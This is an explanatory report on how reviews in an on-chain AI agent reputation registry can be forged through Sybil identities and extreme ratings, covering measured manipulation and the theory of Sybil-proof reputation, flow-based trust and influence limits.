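An agent with n ratings and a mean of m has a rating total of nm. For n + 1 ratings to have a mean of τ, the total must be (n + 1)τ. An attacker can therefore reach any target τ with a single record whose value is

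(n + 1)τ − nm

A rival could lower the translation agent's score from 96, based on 41 reviews, to 30 by adding one record with the value 42 × 30 − 41 × 96, or −2,676. When zero was the lowest possible rating, the same attack took 91 reviews. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and one value of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The attacker needs a more extreme value when an agent has a larger number of honest ratings, but the agent would need about 10³⁶ of them before that value exceeded the registry's limit.

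A buyer's software can defend against this by capping values at some maximum v, such as 100. An attacker who adds k ratings at the maximum brings the total to nm + kv, spread over n + k ratings. To raise the average to a target τ below v, it needs

k = n(τ − m) / (v − τ), rounded up

The table applies this formula to a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, with the study's median cost per review.

| Existing ratings | Mean | Top ratings needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
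|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| 5 | 75 | 8 | $0.02 | $0.44 |
| 41 | 75 | 62 | $0.17 | $3.41 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 1,500 | $4.05 | $82.50 |

With a cap, honest ratings protect the average, because the number of forged ratings needed to shift it grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. But few agents have enough honest ratings for this to help. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Even with the cap, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90. The median cost of doing so was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, all in network fees.

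### Cost compared with gain

Xiong and colleagues used x402 payments to agents on Base to estimate what a score might be worth. Agents with at least one attributable payment had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of a forged review.

This comparison exaggerates the attacker's profit, because the 70 cents is everything the median agent received, whereas a forged review earns only the extra sales it brings. Still, a review that costs 0.27 cents pays for itself if it adds about 0.4% to those receipts and the seller keeps the money without doing the work. The estimate of receipts leaves out payments through shared wallets and escrow accounts, so the agents may have received more.

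The study shows that manipulation is cheap relative to the payments agents receive. It doesn't establish that anyone lost money, and it doesn't measure whether buyers read the scores or paid an agent because of them. The median of 70 cents also means that most paid agents have so far had little income for a forger to increase.

### Reviews without evidence of a job

On Ethereum, 98.7% of feedback records included neither a proof of payment nor a task number. The share was 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

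A real customer might leave out these optional details, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer's address on Base had sent the type of transfer that x402 uses. 93.8% of reviewers had sent none during the study period, and they wrote 94.9% of the feedback. The test is lenient because it counts a payment to anyone, not just to the reviewed agent. But it misses customers who pay from one wallet and review from another, pay on a different chain, or use a free service.

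Some reviewers may not be customers. Several common tags on Ethereum concern whether an agent is reachable and how quickly it responds, which a monitoring service can measure without buying anything. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file at the end of the period, so buyers couldn't use the registry to learn what these agents offered. Many tags on Base concern risk, and some of these agents may have received automatic risk scores. Such scores may be accurate, but they don't show whether an agent delivers what a customer has paid for.

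### Tracing reviewers to a first funder

The registry stops an owner from reviewing its own agent only if the owner uses a registered address, so the owner can avoid the rule by opening another wallet. However, a new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and the first transfer to it leaves a public record.

Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder. If wallet A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, they put B and C in the same group. They also matched addresses across chains, so if one address first funded a reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base, they put both reviewers in one group. They flagged reviewers with a shared funder as Sybil identities and recalculated each agent's score without those reviewers' feedback.

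| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Across the three chains, 28,425 of 34,461 rated agents, or 82%, had no feedback left. The share was much lower on Ethereum than on the other two chains because its flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the feedback, even though they were a large majority of the reviewers.

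The behaviour of some groups of reviewers is strong evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 records about just 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day. On Ethereum, nine reviewers posted 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On Base, one address funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

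### How reliable the flags are

Sharing a first funder doesn't prove that one party controls the wallets. A cryptocurrency exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from the same wallet, and those who withdraw to new wallets will all have the same first funder. A platform that pays its users' first network fees creates the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they describe no similar exclusion for exchange wallets and report no error rate. An unknown share of the flagged reviewers may therefore be independent.

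Of the 770 records on Base with a claimed proof of payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof doesn't indicate whether a review is genuine, because anyone can fill in the field and the registry doesn't check it. But 669 of the records identify payments that took place, all but one of them into a single escrow account on a commerce platform. So about 600 or more of the flagged reviews are linked to a real payment. The reviewers could be farmers who paid themselves or customers whose wallets someone else funded. The payment data can't distinguish the two, because a deposit into the escrow account doesn't identify the job or the agent.

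The method can also miss farmers who withdraw money from several exchanges to give each wallet a different first funder, or who fund the wallets through a contract. Xiong and colleagues found the 80 wallets on Base only by separately tracing contract payments back to the blockchain address behind them.

These errors matter more on Base than on BNB Smart Chain. On BNB Smart Chain, the group of 20 reviewers wrote about three quarters of all feedback, so most of the feedback there came from one apparently coordinated group even if every other flag is wrong. On Base, the 80 wallets account for only 800 of 122,798 records, so the finding that flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback depends much more on the assumption that a shared funder means shared control.

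### What removal did to the remaining scores

Some agents had feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, so they still had a score after the flagged reviewers' feedback was removed. The scores of the 164 such agents on Ethereum fell by a median of 11.0 points. Scores rose by a median of 9.1 points for the 154 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 points for the 2,677 on Base.

The drop on Ethereum is consistent with flagged reviewers inflating scores. The median drop was larger, at 15.9 points, among agents with a valid file and a declared service. Of the rated agents in this group, 81% had some flagged feedback. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers chose the agents buyers were most likely to hire.

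The rise on BNB Smart Chain means that flagged reviewers had been pulling scores down. This could be sabotage, but a simpler explanation is that they may have used the rating scale differently. In the group of 20 reviewers, 73% of the scores were exactly 70. If other reviewers gave 100 for satisfactory work, removing the 70s would raise the average even though nobody had tried to harm the agents. Without a common scale, a change in points isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

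### Later measurements and outside filters

A separate analysis on Ethereum's research forum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that ordinary wallets supplied most of the feedback and that agents rarely rated each other. It was more positive than Xiong and colleagues in finding that agents' activity outside the blockchain leaves measurable traces in the registry. It adds that these traces probably arise because busier agents have more chances to receive feedback, so the traces may reflect an agent's activity more than its trustworthiness.

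Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to Ethereum's team and revised the paper after its comments. In the October 2026 version, they describe the open format as intentional but recommend changes including common scales, limits on each reviewer's influence and feedback tied to verifiable interactions. They also say that the system of reviewer reputations the standard's writers expected doesn't yet exist.

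Some services try to fill the gap. Helixa, which Xiong and colleagues cite, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. RNWY checks the age of reviewers' wallets, reasoning that age is hard for an attacker to fake. This would expose a group of wallets created yesterday, but a patient attacker can open wallets now and use them in a year. Checking wallet age also counts against honest newcomers. QuickNode warns that a thief with a reviewer's private key can post feedback from that reviewer's address.

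Some outside services don't show whether they have filtered the feedback they report. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a format for collecting ERC-8004 feedback, stores an agent's average score and the number of records. Another agent that reads only these two figures can't tell which reviewers they include, so it may mistake an unfiltered average for a filtered one.

If the larger travel company's booking agent ignored all the flagged reviewers on Base, about seven out of eight rated agents would be left with no score. Under the company's rule, each would start with an advance of $5 instead of the $20 that a good score allows. The company would avoid relying on forged praise, but the registry would no longer help it choose among most of those sellers.

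## What can be proved about fake identities

Tracing first funders is a way of guessing which reviewers are fake, and some guesses will be wrong. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have studied whether a system can avoid guessing, either by preventing fake identities or by calculating scores so that fake identities don't benefit their owner.

### Why one party can pass as many

Douceur (2002) named the problem in *The Sybil Attack*. His model favors honest participants. A shared network delivers every message to everyone within a fixed time, no participant can block another, and the cryptography works. But participants know each other only through identities, such as public keys. An honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present several.

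If no trusted authority certifies identities, a participant can test them itself or rely on identities it has already accepted. A direct test must require work that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving a separate computational puzzle for each identity within a time limit. Douceur showed that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ identities. If the puzzle is easy enough for a laptop, an operator with a thousand laptops' worth of computing power can pass as a thousand participants.

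The tests must also run at the same time. Otherwise the operator can use the same computer to pass the test for one identity after another, without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a tester can make each identity store a large file and keep asking for pieces of it. But honest participants would then have to give up most of their disk space.

Relying on accepted identities to vouch for newcomers is no safer. Suppose a participant accepts any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for. Then q dishonest parties can introduce as many fake identities as they like, and a smaller group can do the same if it has the resources to pass q direct tests. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even one party with few resources can create several identities by showing a different one to each group of q participants. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 5, it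 can create 200 identities.

Douceur concluded that stopping the attack without an authority requires that participants have nearly equal resources, that they all test all identities at the same time, and that the number of vouchers required exceed the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. He argued that no large network can meet these conditions. An open agent registry is far from meeting them, since operators with very different budgets can register at any time. A registration fee is a resource test that uses money instead of computing power, so an operator that can afford 10,000 fees can get 10,000 identities.

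Some systems depend on an authority in ways that aren't obvious. One of Douceur's examples is a system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for newer addresses would unintentionally undo much of the protection this gave against fake identities.

### Reputation as a function on a graph

Even if a registry can't keep fake identities out, it might be able to make them useless. To study this, researchers represent a market as a *graph*, in which each node is an identity and an arrow from A to B means that A vouches for B. An arrow can have a weight, such as a number of good jobs or an amount of money. A *reputation function* uses the graph to give each node a score. A simple one counts the arrows that point to a node. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, counts arrows from high-scoring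 nodes more heavily.

Both functions are *symmetric*, meaning that a node's score depends only on its place in the pattern of arrows. A function is *Sybil-proof* if nobody can gain by adding fake identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones that give everyone the same score.

In the proof, an attacker copies the whole graph. Suppose A, B and C are honest agents and M is the attacker. M creates four fake identities and connects them with the same arrows that connect A, B, C and M.

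| Real graph | M's copy |
|---|---|
| A vouches for C | A′ vouches for C′ |
| B vouches for C | B′ vouches for C′ |
| C vouches for B | C′ vouches for B′ |
| Nobody vouches for M | Nobody vouches for M′ |

If every node swaps places with its copy, the graph stays the same. A symmetric function must therefore give C′ the same score as C. If the score is a count of arrows, both get 2. A more sophisticated symmetric function would produce different numbers, but C and C′ would still be equal. M started in last place and now owns an identity that ties for first, although no honest agent has vouched for it.

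Copying a real registry would not cost much. Base had 122,798 feedback records in May 2026. At the median fee of $0.0027 that Xiong and colleagues reported, reposting them all for a copied set of agents would cost about $330, plus the fees for registering the copies.

The theorem applies only to functions whose sole input is the graph. A registry could also use dates, since the copies are newer than the originals, but that check has the same weaknesses as RNWY's wallet-age check.

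### Scores with a starting point

Choosing a starting node breaks the symmetry. Suppose A is the travel company's booking agent, and a node's score measures how much trust reaches it from A along the arrows. M can copy A, but the company still measures trust from the real A. No arrow leads from the real graph to the copy, so C′ scores zero. M can get a positive score only if an honest agent that A's trust reaches, such as C, vouches for it.

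With this approach, an agent no longer has one public score, because each buyer can measure trust from a different starting point. An honest newcomer also scores zero until it has dealt with somebody the buyer trusts, directly or indirectly. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* describes full personalisation as necessary for a Sybil-proof system. It isn't sufficient, because what happens after trust reaches the attacker also matters.

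### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced in 2003, is a well-known system with fixed starting points. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where participants, or peers, download files from strangers. It works in four steps:

1. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good downloads for every other peer, and replaces negative results with zero.
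2. It divides each result by the sum of its results, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. A peer that claims a million good downloads then has no more trust to give than one that claims ten.
3. The system passes trust along these links. Each peer's new score is the sum of what others give it, weighted by their own current scores. The system repeats this until the scores settle.
4. In every round, a fixed share *a* of all trust goes back to a list of *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's founders.

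If c_ij is the share of its trust that peer i gives to peer j, the final scores satisfy

t_j = (1 − a) × Σ c_ij t_i + a × p_j

Here the sum runs over all peers i, and p_j is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted peers if j is one of them, and zero otherwise. A peer's score is also the share of time a long random walk spends at that peer. At each step, the walk returns to a pre-trusted peer with probability a, and otherwise follows one of the current peer's links.

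Suppose P is the only pre-trusted peer. It gives 90% of its trust to an honest peer H and 10% to the attacker M, while H gives all its trust to P. With a = 0.2, the scores depend on what M does with its own trust:

| | M gives its trust to P | M and a fake identity trust only each other |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.556 | 0.472 |
| H | 0.400 | 0.340 |
| M | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| Fake identity | – | 0.084 |

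One fake identity more than doubles M's score, because a walker that reaches M keeps going back and forth between M and the fake until it returns to P. If the walker never returned to P, M and the fake would end up with all the trust in the network.

The returns to P limit the gain. The group's total score equals the trust entering it from outside each round, divided by a. In the example this is about 0.038 / 0.2, or 0.189. M can't raise it by adding more fake identities because one fake identity already keeps all the trust inside the group. A larger a would reduce the gain but would also concentrate the scores on pre-trusted peers and those close to them.

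EigenTrust is also vulnerable because somebody has to choose the pre-trusted peers. The system gives everyone the same scores, so a careless choice or a stolen key affects every user. An attacker can also supply good files under one name, earn trust from honest peers, and pass that trust to a partner that supplies malware.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

Flow-based scores avoid the problem of trust going round in circles by treating each arrow as a pipe with limited capacity. Suppose the booking agent trusts A and C for up to $50 each, and A and C each trust agent B for up to $10. The *maximum flow* from the booking agent to B is the most that can pass at once without exceeding any arrow's capacity. Here it is $20, with $10 through A and $10 through C.

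A *cut* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the booking agent to B. The two arrows leaving the booking agent form a cut with a capacity of $100, and the two entering B form one with a capacity of $20. Everything that reaches B has to cross every cut, so the maximum flow can't exceed the capacity of the smallest cut. The two are always equal, by a standard theorem from the 1950s.

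Suppose B is malicious and creates four Sybil identities, with arrows of capacity 1,000 among them, as in an illustration by Zhang and colleagues in *AgentValve*. Any flow to B or its fake identities must still cross the $20 cut, so none of them can receive more than $20, even if B adds four thousand more identities.

The same argument works for any graph. The smallest cut between the buyer and an attacker divides the nodes into a buyer's side and an attacker's side. Any fake identities go on the attacker's side. Since no honest agent vouches for them, no new arrow crosses from the buyer's side, and the capacity of the cut stays the same. Therefore, none of the attacker's names can score higher than the attacker did before adding them.

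The assumption that honest agents don't vouch for fake identities is essential. If B tricks A into trusting a fake identity for another $10, the cut grows to $30. An attacker can also increase the cut by doing good work for A and C, so the guarantee's strength depends on how carefully honest agents extend trust.

### Protecting a score's value and its rank

Cheng and Friedman described a general family of scores based on paths and flows and gave conditions under which they are Sybil-proof. With maximum flow, no set of fake identities can raise an agent's score, but an attacker can still overtake a rival in rank by lowering the rival's score.

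Suppose the buyer trusts M for up to 10 and an honest agent H for up to 5, and M trusts H for up to 10. H can receive 5 directly and 10 through M, so it scores 15. M then withdraws its trust in H and vouches for a fake identity instead.

| | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| H | 15 | 5 |
| M | 10 | 10 |
| Fake identity | – | 10 |

M's score hasn't risen, so the value guarantee holds, but M and its fake identity now hold the top two places. The guarantee is therefore not enough for a buyer that chooses the highest-ranked agent.

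Scoring each agent by its single strongest path from the buyer protects rank better. Suppose a path is as strong as its weakest arrow. If H's best path passed through M, M would score at least as much as H. So if H scores more than M, H's best path avoids M, and M can't weaken it. M can still break a tie, but it can't overtake an agent that scored above it.

However, this score ignores corroboration, so ten independent contacts that each trust a supplier for $10 count no more than one would. A sum of flows uses all ten opinions, but it can let an attacker lower a rival's score by withdrawing its own opinion.

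Maximum flow can also fail to distinguish between good suppliers. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reputation system based on agents' payment histories, points out that when several sellers reach the limit set by the buyer's own payments, the score can't rank them.

Fake identities can also produce ties, since each one may score as high as its owner. These ties help an operator that wants to crowd out competitors. In Kerr and Cohen's simulated markets, sellers profited from listing the same goods under many accounts, and a limit on each account's score wouldn't stop that.

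One operator could use several names to collect more than one of the travel company's separate $20 advances to strangers, and payments raise the same problem. The $20 cut limits the total that can be lost to B and its fakes only if each payment uses up capacity along its path, as it does in AgentValve.

### What happens when trust is spent

So far, the graph has stayed the same while a buyer used it, but Resnick and Sami, in *Sybilproof Transitive Trust Protocols* (2009), studied how trust changes as participants rely on it. Each participant keeps a trust account for every other participant. It deals with another directly if the balance would cover the loss from a bad outcome, and otherwise it can go through a chain of accounts. For example, the booking agent might have a zero balance for the translation agent but a $20 balance for A, which has a $20 balance for the translation agent.

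Chains allow more trade but give attackers more to exploit. Resnick and Sami required protocols to be *sum-sybilproof*, a safety condition on the combined trust of all the identities one attacker controls. They proved that under any protocol that meets this condition, a transaction that is profitable on average can still reduce the expected total trust in the accounts. A community that wants its trust to grow may therefore have to limit how often it relies on chains. Their hedged-transitive protocol achieves the best expected growth possible under the condition.

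Seuken and Parkes (2014) note in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* that the buyer in Resnick and Sami's model observes whether an outcome was good or bad, so it can identify a cheat immediately. This assumption is more realistic when a translation never arrives than when it contains a subtle error in a medicine's name, which the buyer may not notice.

### What a referral system has to give up

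Seuken and Parkes examined a network in which agents do work for each other without payment, as in file sharing. All agents do work of equal quality, but each would rather receive work than do it. Only the agents involved in a transaction can observe it. They may report it afterwards to a central server, which can't check whether their reports are true. Agents don't trust each other until one has worked for the other, and they can create new identities with almost no effort.

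When an agent gets requests for work from several others, it helps the one with the highest score. The server calculates these scores separately from each agent's point of view, so the system already has a starting point. Adding an unconnected identity must also leave everyone's score unchanged, and scores must not depend on names.

Seuken and Parkes studied how far such a system can use referrals, for example when agent J, which has worked for agent I, reports that others have worked for J.

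- Under *strong transitive trust*, J can do enough work for I that I will then help any number of agents J refers.
- Under *weak transitive trust*, J can do enough work for I that I will then help at least one agent J refers.
- A system is *misreport-proof* if an agent can't raise its own score or lower a competitor's by making false reports.

They also distinguished two kinds of Sybil attack. In a weakly beneficial attack, J receives some work it wouldn't otherwise have received, without lowering its own score. In a strongly beneficial attack, the amount of work J receives for each unit it does can grow without limit.

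The paper's first theorem is that any misreport-proof system with strong transitive trust permits strongly beneficial attacks. The proof resembles the copying argument. If agent I would help any number of real agents that agent J refers, it must also help any number of names that J has invented, because the reports about them look the same.

Their own Drop-Edge design, for example, calculates scores from maximum flows and ignores all reports by agents that are currently asking for work. Suppose J does 10 units of work for I, then creates fake identities and reports that each has done 10 units for J. Maximum flow limits each fake identity's score to 10, but J can create as many fakes as it likes. If a thousand of them each receive one unit of work, J gets 1,000 units of work in return for 10.

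Seuken and Parkes compared Drop-Edge with two variants and with a system that gives everyone the same score:

| System | Referrals it honours | Misreport-proof | Sybil attacks still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | Any number | Yes | Strongly beneficial |
| Variant 1 | At least one | Yes | Weakly beneficial only |
| Variant 2 | At least one | No | None |
| Same score for everyone | None | Yes | None |

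In Variant 1, agent I keeps a balance for each contact. The balance rises when the contact works for I and falls when I helps somebody because of the contact's reports. Once a contact J's balance runs out, I ignores its referrals, so J can't profit from an endless supply of fake identities. The same limit applies to honest referrals. If J has done 10 units of work for I and knows fifty good agents, its balance will run out before I has helped most of them.

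Variant 2 lowers J's own score whenever an agent J referred receives work. J then gains nothing from inventing identities, because the drop in its own score offsets whatever they receive. But an honest J also loses part of its score when it reports a colleague's good work, so it has a reason not to report it.

Seuken and Parkes proved that no design can avoid the trade-off entirely. Under the two basic conditions, a misreport-proof system with even weak transitive trust always permits weakly beneficial attacks. They offered their mechanism as a proof of concept and left its effect on efficiency for later experiments, so it is less clear how much the trade-off matters in practice.

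These results don't carry over directly to a market with payments. In the work network, when J reports that an agent worked for it, J also admits to having received work, which could count against J. A satisfied buyer's review doesn't count against the buyer in this way, which is why Seuken and Parkes say that Cheng and Friedman's results don't apply to their own setting.

If payment and delivery could happen at the same moment, agents wouldn't need a reputation score to solve the problem, because an operator would have to fund its fake identities before they could buy anything. But the translation agent wants its $60 in advance, and whoever acts first has to trust the other side.

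Seuken and Parkes suggest credit networks as a way to use referrals where trust already exists. If A vouches for an agent in such a network, A pays when that agent fails to repay. An operator that vouches for its own fake identity has to pay that identity's debts, so it gains nothing. A contact that accepts this risk gives much stronger evidence than one that only posts a review. But a new market may have few agents willing to accept liability for each other, and Seuken and Parkes designed their own mechanisms for settings where no such relationships exist.

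### Trust that one identity earned honestly

These theorems limit what an attacker gains by adding identities, but they don't prevent an attacker from earning trust under a single name and then betraying it. Suppose agent B spends several months translating well for A and C, and each raises its trust in B from $10 to $500. The maximum flow from the booking agent to B is now $100, because the booking agent still trusts A and C for only $50 each. B can take that $100 without creating any fake identities.

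The $100 limit holds however much trust B earns from A and C, because it depends only on the booking agent's own two arrows. The booking agent can't infer from this limit whether B will cheat. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) instead describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user, so the loss per interaction becomes small over a long history. Early losses can still be significant, and a buyer that makes only one large purchase has no long history over which to spread them.

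## Limits on what each reviewer and each report can do

A flow-based score needs a network of agents that already vouch for each other. Most open registries have only a list of reviews, which the buyer's software has to turn into a number. Several controls can limit how far a false review moves that number.

### Averages that ignore extreme values

Suppose ten honest buyers rate a supplier at 60 out of 100, and its operator adds fake ratings of 100. A buyer's software could combine the ratings using the mean, the median (the middle rating in a sorted list), or a trimmed mean, which here drops the top and bottom 20% of ratings and averages the rest.

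| Fake ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 73.3 | 68.9 | 60 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 11 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 100 |
| 30 | 90 | 96.7 | 100 |

The operator needs 30 fakes to reach 90 under the mean, 20 under the trimmed mean and only 11 under the median. A small minority of fakes has no effect on the median, but fakes determine it as soon as they outnumber the honest ratings.

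Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed mean because either one would stop a single rating of −2,676 from ruining a score. But a median offers little protection when honest reviews are scarce. If an agent has four honest reviews, five fake ones would outnumber them and cost about 1.4 cents on Base.

### Limits on the party behind the identities

On Base, one reviewer posted 1,181 records about the same agent. Counting only one review per reviewer would stop this, but the operator could post from 1,181 wallets instead.

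Giving new identities little weight has the same weakness. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, limits the influence of each fake identity, but their combined influence still grows with their number. If a newcomer has a hundredth of the weight of an established reviewer, a thousand newcomers have the weight of ten established reviewers. The protocol also makes newcomers wait before they gain influence, which the paper calls a weak barrier against patient attackers.

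The limit therefore has to apply to whoever controls the identities. Xiong and colleagues recommend grouping reviewers by first funder or by verified identity and capping each group's contribution. They would also extend the ban on self-review from the owner's address to every wallet in the owner's funding group. Grouping by funder could make thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange share a single cap, so verified identity is better where it exists.

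The number of identities can be far larger than the number of parties behind them. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Many of those agents may be legitimate, but if each had a vote, the average principal would have nearly ninety votes.

A cap per party doesn't stop an operator from buying reviews from real, unconnected people. To catch those reviews, the software has to check whether a reviewer's past reports were accurate.

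### A budget that accurate reviews enlarge

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), summarise an algorithm they had published the year before, the Influence Limiter. It gives each reviewer a small budget of influence that grows only when its reviews improve predictions. For a single buyer, it works like this:

1. The software starts with a prediction of how well a supplier will do. Reviews arrive one at a time, and each changes the prediction.
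2. When the buyer later rates the supplier, the software checks whether each review moved the prediction closer to that rating or further away.
3. A reviewer's budget is a small starting amount, plus all the improvement its reviews have caused, minus all the harm.
4. For the next supplier, the software shrinks the reviewer's effect until the most harm it could do is no greater than its budget.

The designer chooses n, the number of fake identities the system must withstand, and c, the most damage they may do in total. Each reviewer starts with c/n. No identity can do more than c/n net damage, so n of them can't do more than c. The guarantee doesn't depend on what share of reviewers are honest.

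For example, let n be 100 and c be 1, so each budget starts at 0.01. The prediction is the probability that a supplier delivers, and damage is any increase in the prediction's squared error. A reviewer with a budget of 0.01 can move the prediction 1% of the way to its own estimate, and one with a budget of 1 or more can move it all the way. Suppose the prediction always starts at 0.5, the reviewer always says 0.9, and the suppliers deliver.

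| Accurate reviews so far | Budget | Prediction after the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.521 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.607 |
| 15 | 1.058 | 0.900 |

If a new fake identity rates a supplier 1.0 and the supplier then fails, the prediction moves only to 0.505 and the squared error rises by 0.005, compared with 0.75 without the limit. Over the life of the system, the hundred fake identities together can add at most 1 to the total squared error, the same increase as changing one prediction from certain and correct to certain and wrong.

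Fake reviewers can't build up their budgets by agreeing with each other, because a review that repeats the current prediction doesn't change it and adds nothing to the reviewer's budget. Mixing accurate and false reviews doesn't work for long either. While a budget is small, an accurate review multiplies it by about 1.4 and an equally confident wrong one by about 0.6, so one of each leaves about 84% of it.

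An attacker can still do as much harm as it has done good, plus c/n. After 15 accurate reviews in the example, one lie can add the full 0.75. If the software doesn't weight errors by price, the attacker can earn its budget by reviewing five-cent services accurately and use it to lie about a $60 one. The algorithm also counts only a review's immediate effect on the prediction, not how it may distort later predictions.

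The buyer must also rate enough suppliers itself to test the reviewers, so a company that buys only once can't use this method. A group of buyers can share one set of budgets, but then an operator that gets fake buyers into the group can confirm its own reviews.

### What the limit costs honest reviewers

The software can't tell a new honest reviewer from a new fake, so it ignores most of what both report. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the information their algorithm discards from each honest reviewer grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). In 2008 they proved that every algorithm with the same guarantee must discard about that much in the worst case, because someone guessing at random can look well informed until they have submitted many reviews.

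Stronger protection requires relatively few extra reviews, because the number needed grows logarithmically with the number of fakes. In the example, an honest reviewer needs 15 accurate reviews to gain full influence if the system must withstand 100 fakes, and 29 if it must withstand 10,000. But protecting against an unlimited number of fakes would require discarding everything honest reviewers report. Something outside the algorithm, such as identity checks or fees, must therefore still limit how many names one party can have.

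Even 15 reviews is a lot for one reviewer in a young market. Reviewers on Ethereum had written an average of about five each by May 2026. An honest reviewer in the example who has written five accurate reviews moves a prediction by about two percentage points.

### Proof that a job took place

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review refer to something a buyer can verify, such as a settled x402 payment or a task that another party has confirmed. If that is too strict at first, they suggest that the registry show how many of an agent's reviews have such evidence and how many don't.

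Requiring a purchase for each rating protects an agent against rivals better than it protects buyers against self-praise. In the earlier example, a rival needed 91 zero ratings to lower the translation agent's score from 96 to 30. If each rating required a $60 purchase, the rival would have to pay its victim $5,460. The attack would be much cheaper if the agent also sold one-cent jobs and the score weighted all reviews equally.

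An operator that pays its own agent gets the money back, so it could reuse the same $60 to produce 41 paid reviews and $2,460 of apparent sales. Xiong and colleagues suggest weighting reviews by payment volume as one way to make influence expensive, but this makes circular payments more valuable to the operator.

A marketplace fee would make self-payment costly. If the marketplace kept 5% of each payment, the 41 payments would cost the operator $123. A good score lets the operator take an extra $15 from each company that follows the example's rule, so it would need to cheat nine companies to recover the fee. Honest buyers and sellers would bear the same 5% fee.

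Requiring proof of payment also excludes some honest reviewers, such as customers who used a free service or paid from a different wallet. And on a public blockchain, it would let competitors see what each reviewer bought.

### Deposits, penalties and who judges

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a reviewer put down a deposit when it posts a review and forfeit it if someone successfully disputes the review. They argue that the cost of changing a score should rise with the value the score controls.

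Suppose 41 fake reviews let a cheat take an extra $15 from each of 100 companies, and it keeps that $1,500 even if someone later exposes the reviews. If a judge exposes one such scheme in ten and takes all 41 deposits, each deposit has to be at least $366 for the scheme to lose money on average. If the judge exposes half of such schemes, about $73 is enough.

Few buyers of a $60 translation would lock up $366 to review it. If the judge mistakenly took 1% of honest reviewers' deposits, an honest review would cost its author $3.66 on average, with nothing in return. The buyers with the most useful warnings may be the least able to afford the deposit, because someone who has just lost $60 to a cheat would have to find another $366 to report the cheat. Reid and colleagues argue that reputation systems for agents must actively encourage negative reports, but a deposit discourages them.

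Xiong and colleagues don't say who should judge disputes. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations that share a contract use it to specify arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods, though they note that such a process works only at human speed. In an open market, nobody has the authority to appoint an arbitrator for everyone. Judging the translation also requires someone who reads Portuguese, whose time may cost more than the $60 in dispute. A language model would be cheaper, but it might make the same mistakes as the translation agent.

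A system can also make false reports cost a reporter its credibility instead of its money. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a mechanism called RepVote, which uses a reporter's record to decide whether its reports justify the cost of checking them. With v reports that proved valid and f that proved invalid, a reporter's reliability is

(v + 2) / (v + f + 3)

A new reporter starts with a reliability of 2/3, just enough for one report to trigger a check. The formula lets a reporter keep its reliability up by mixing true reports with false ones. If it makes one true report for every two false ones, its reliability never falls below 1/3.

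The paper's remedy is to make each invalid report count several times as much as a valid one. With a factor of three, the reliability of a reporter that is wrong half the time settles at 0.25 instead of 0.5, but it falls no further, however many false reports the reporter makes at that rate. The Influence Limiter doesn't have this problem, because it adds and subtracts amounts of benefit and harm instead of tracking a ratio. Both methods need a reliable way to find out which reports were true.

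### Letting old reviews expire

Expiry dates remove reviews of a model that the operator may have replaced, even if no one detects the change. They also force a reputation farmer to keep working, or keep posting fake reviews, to maintain its score.

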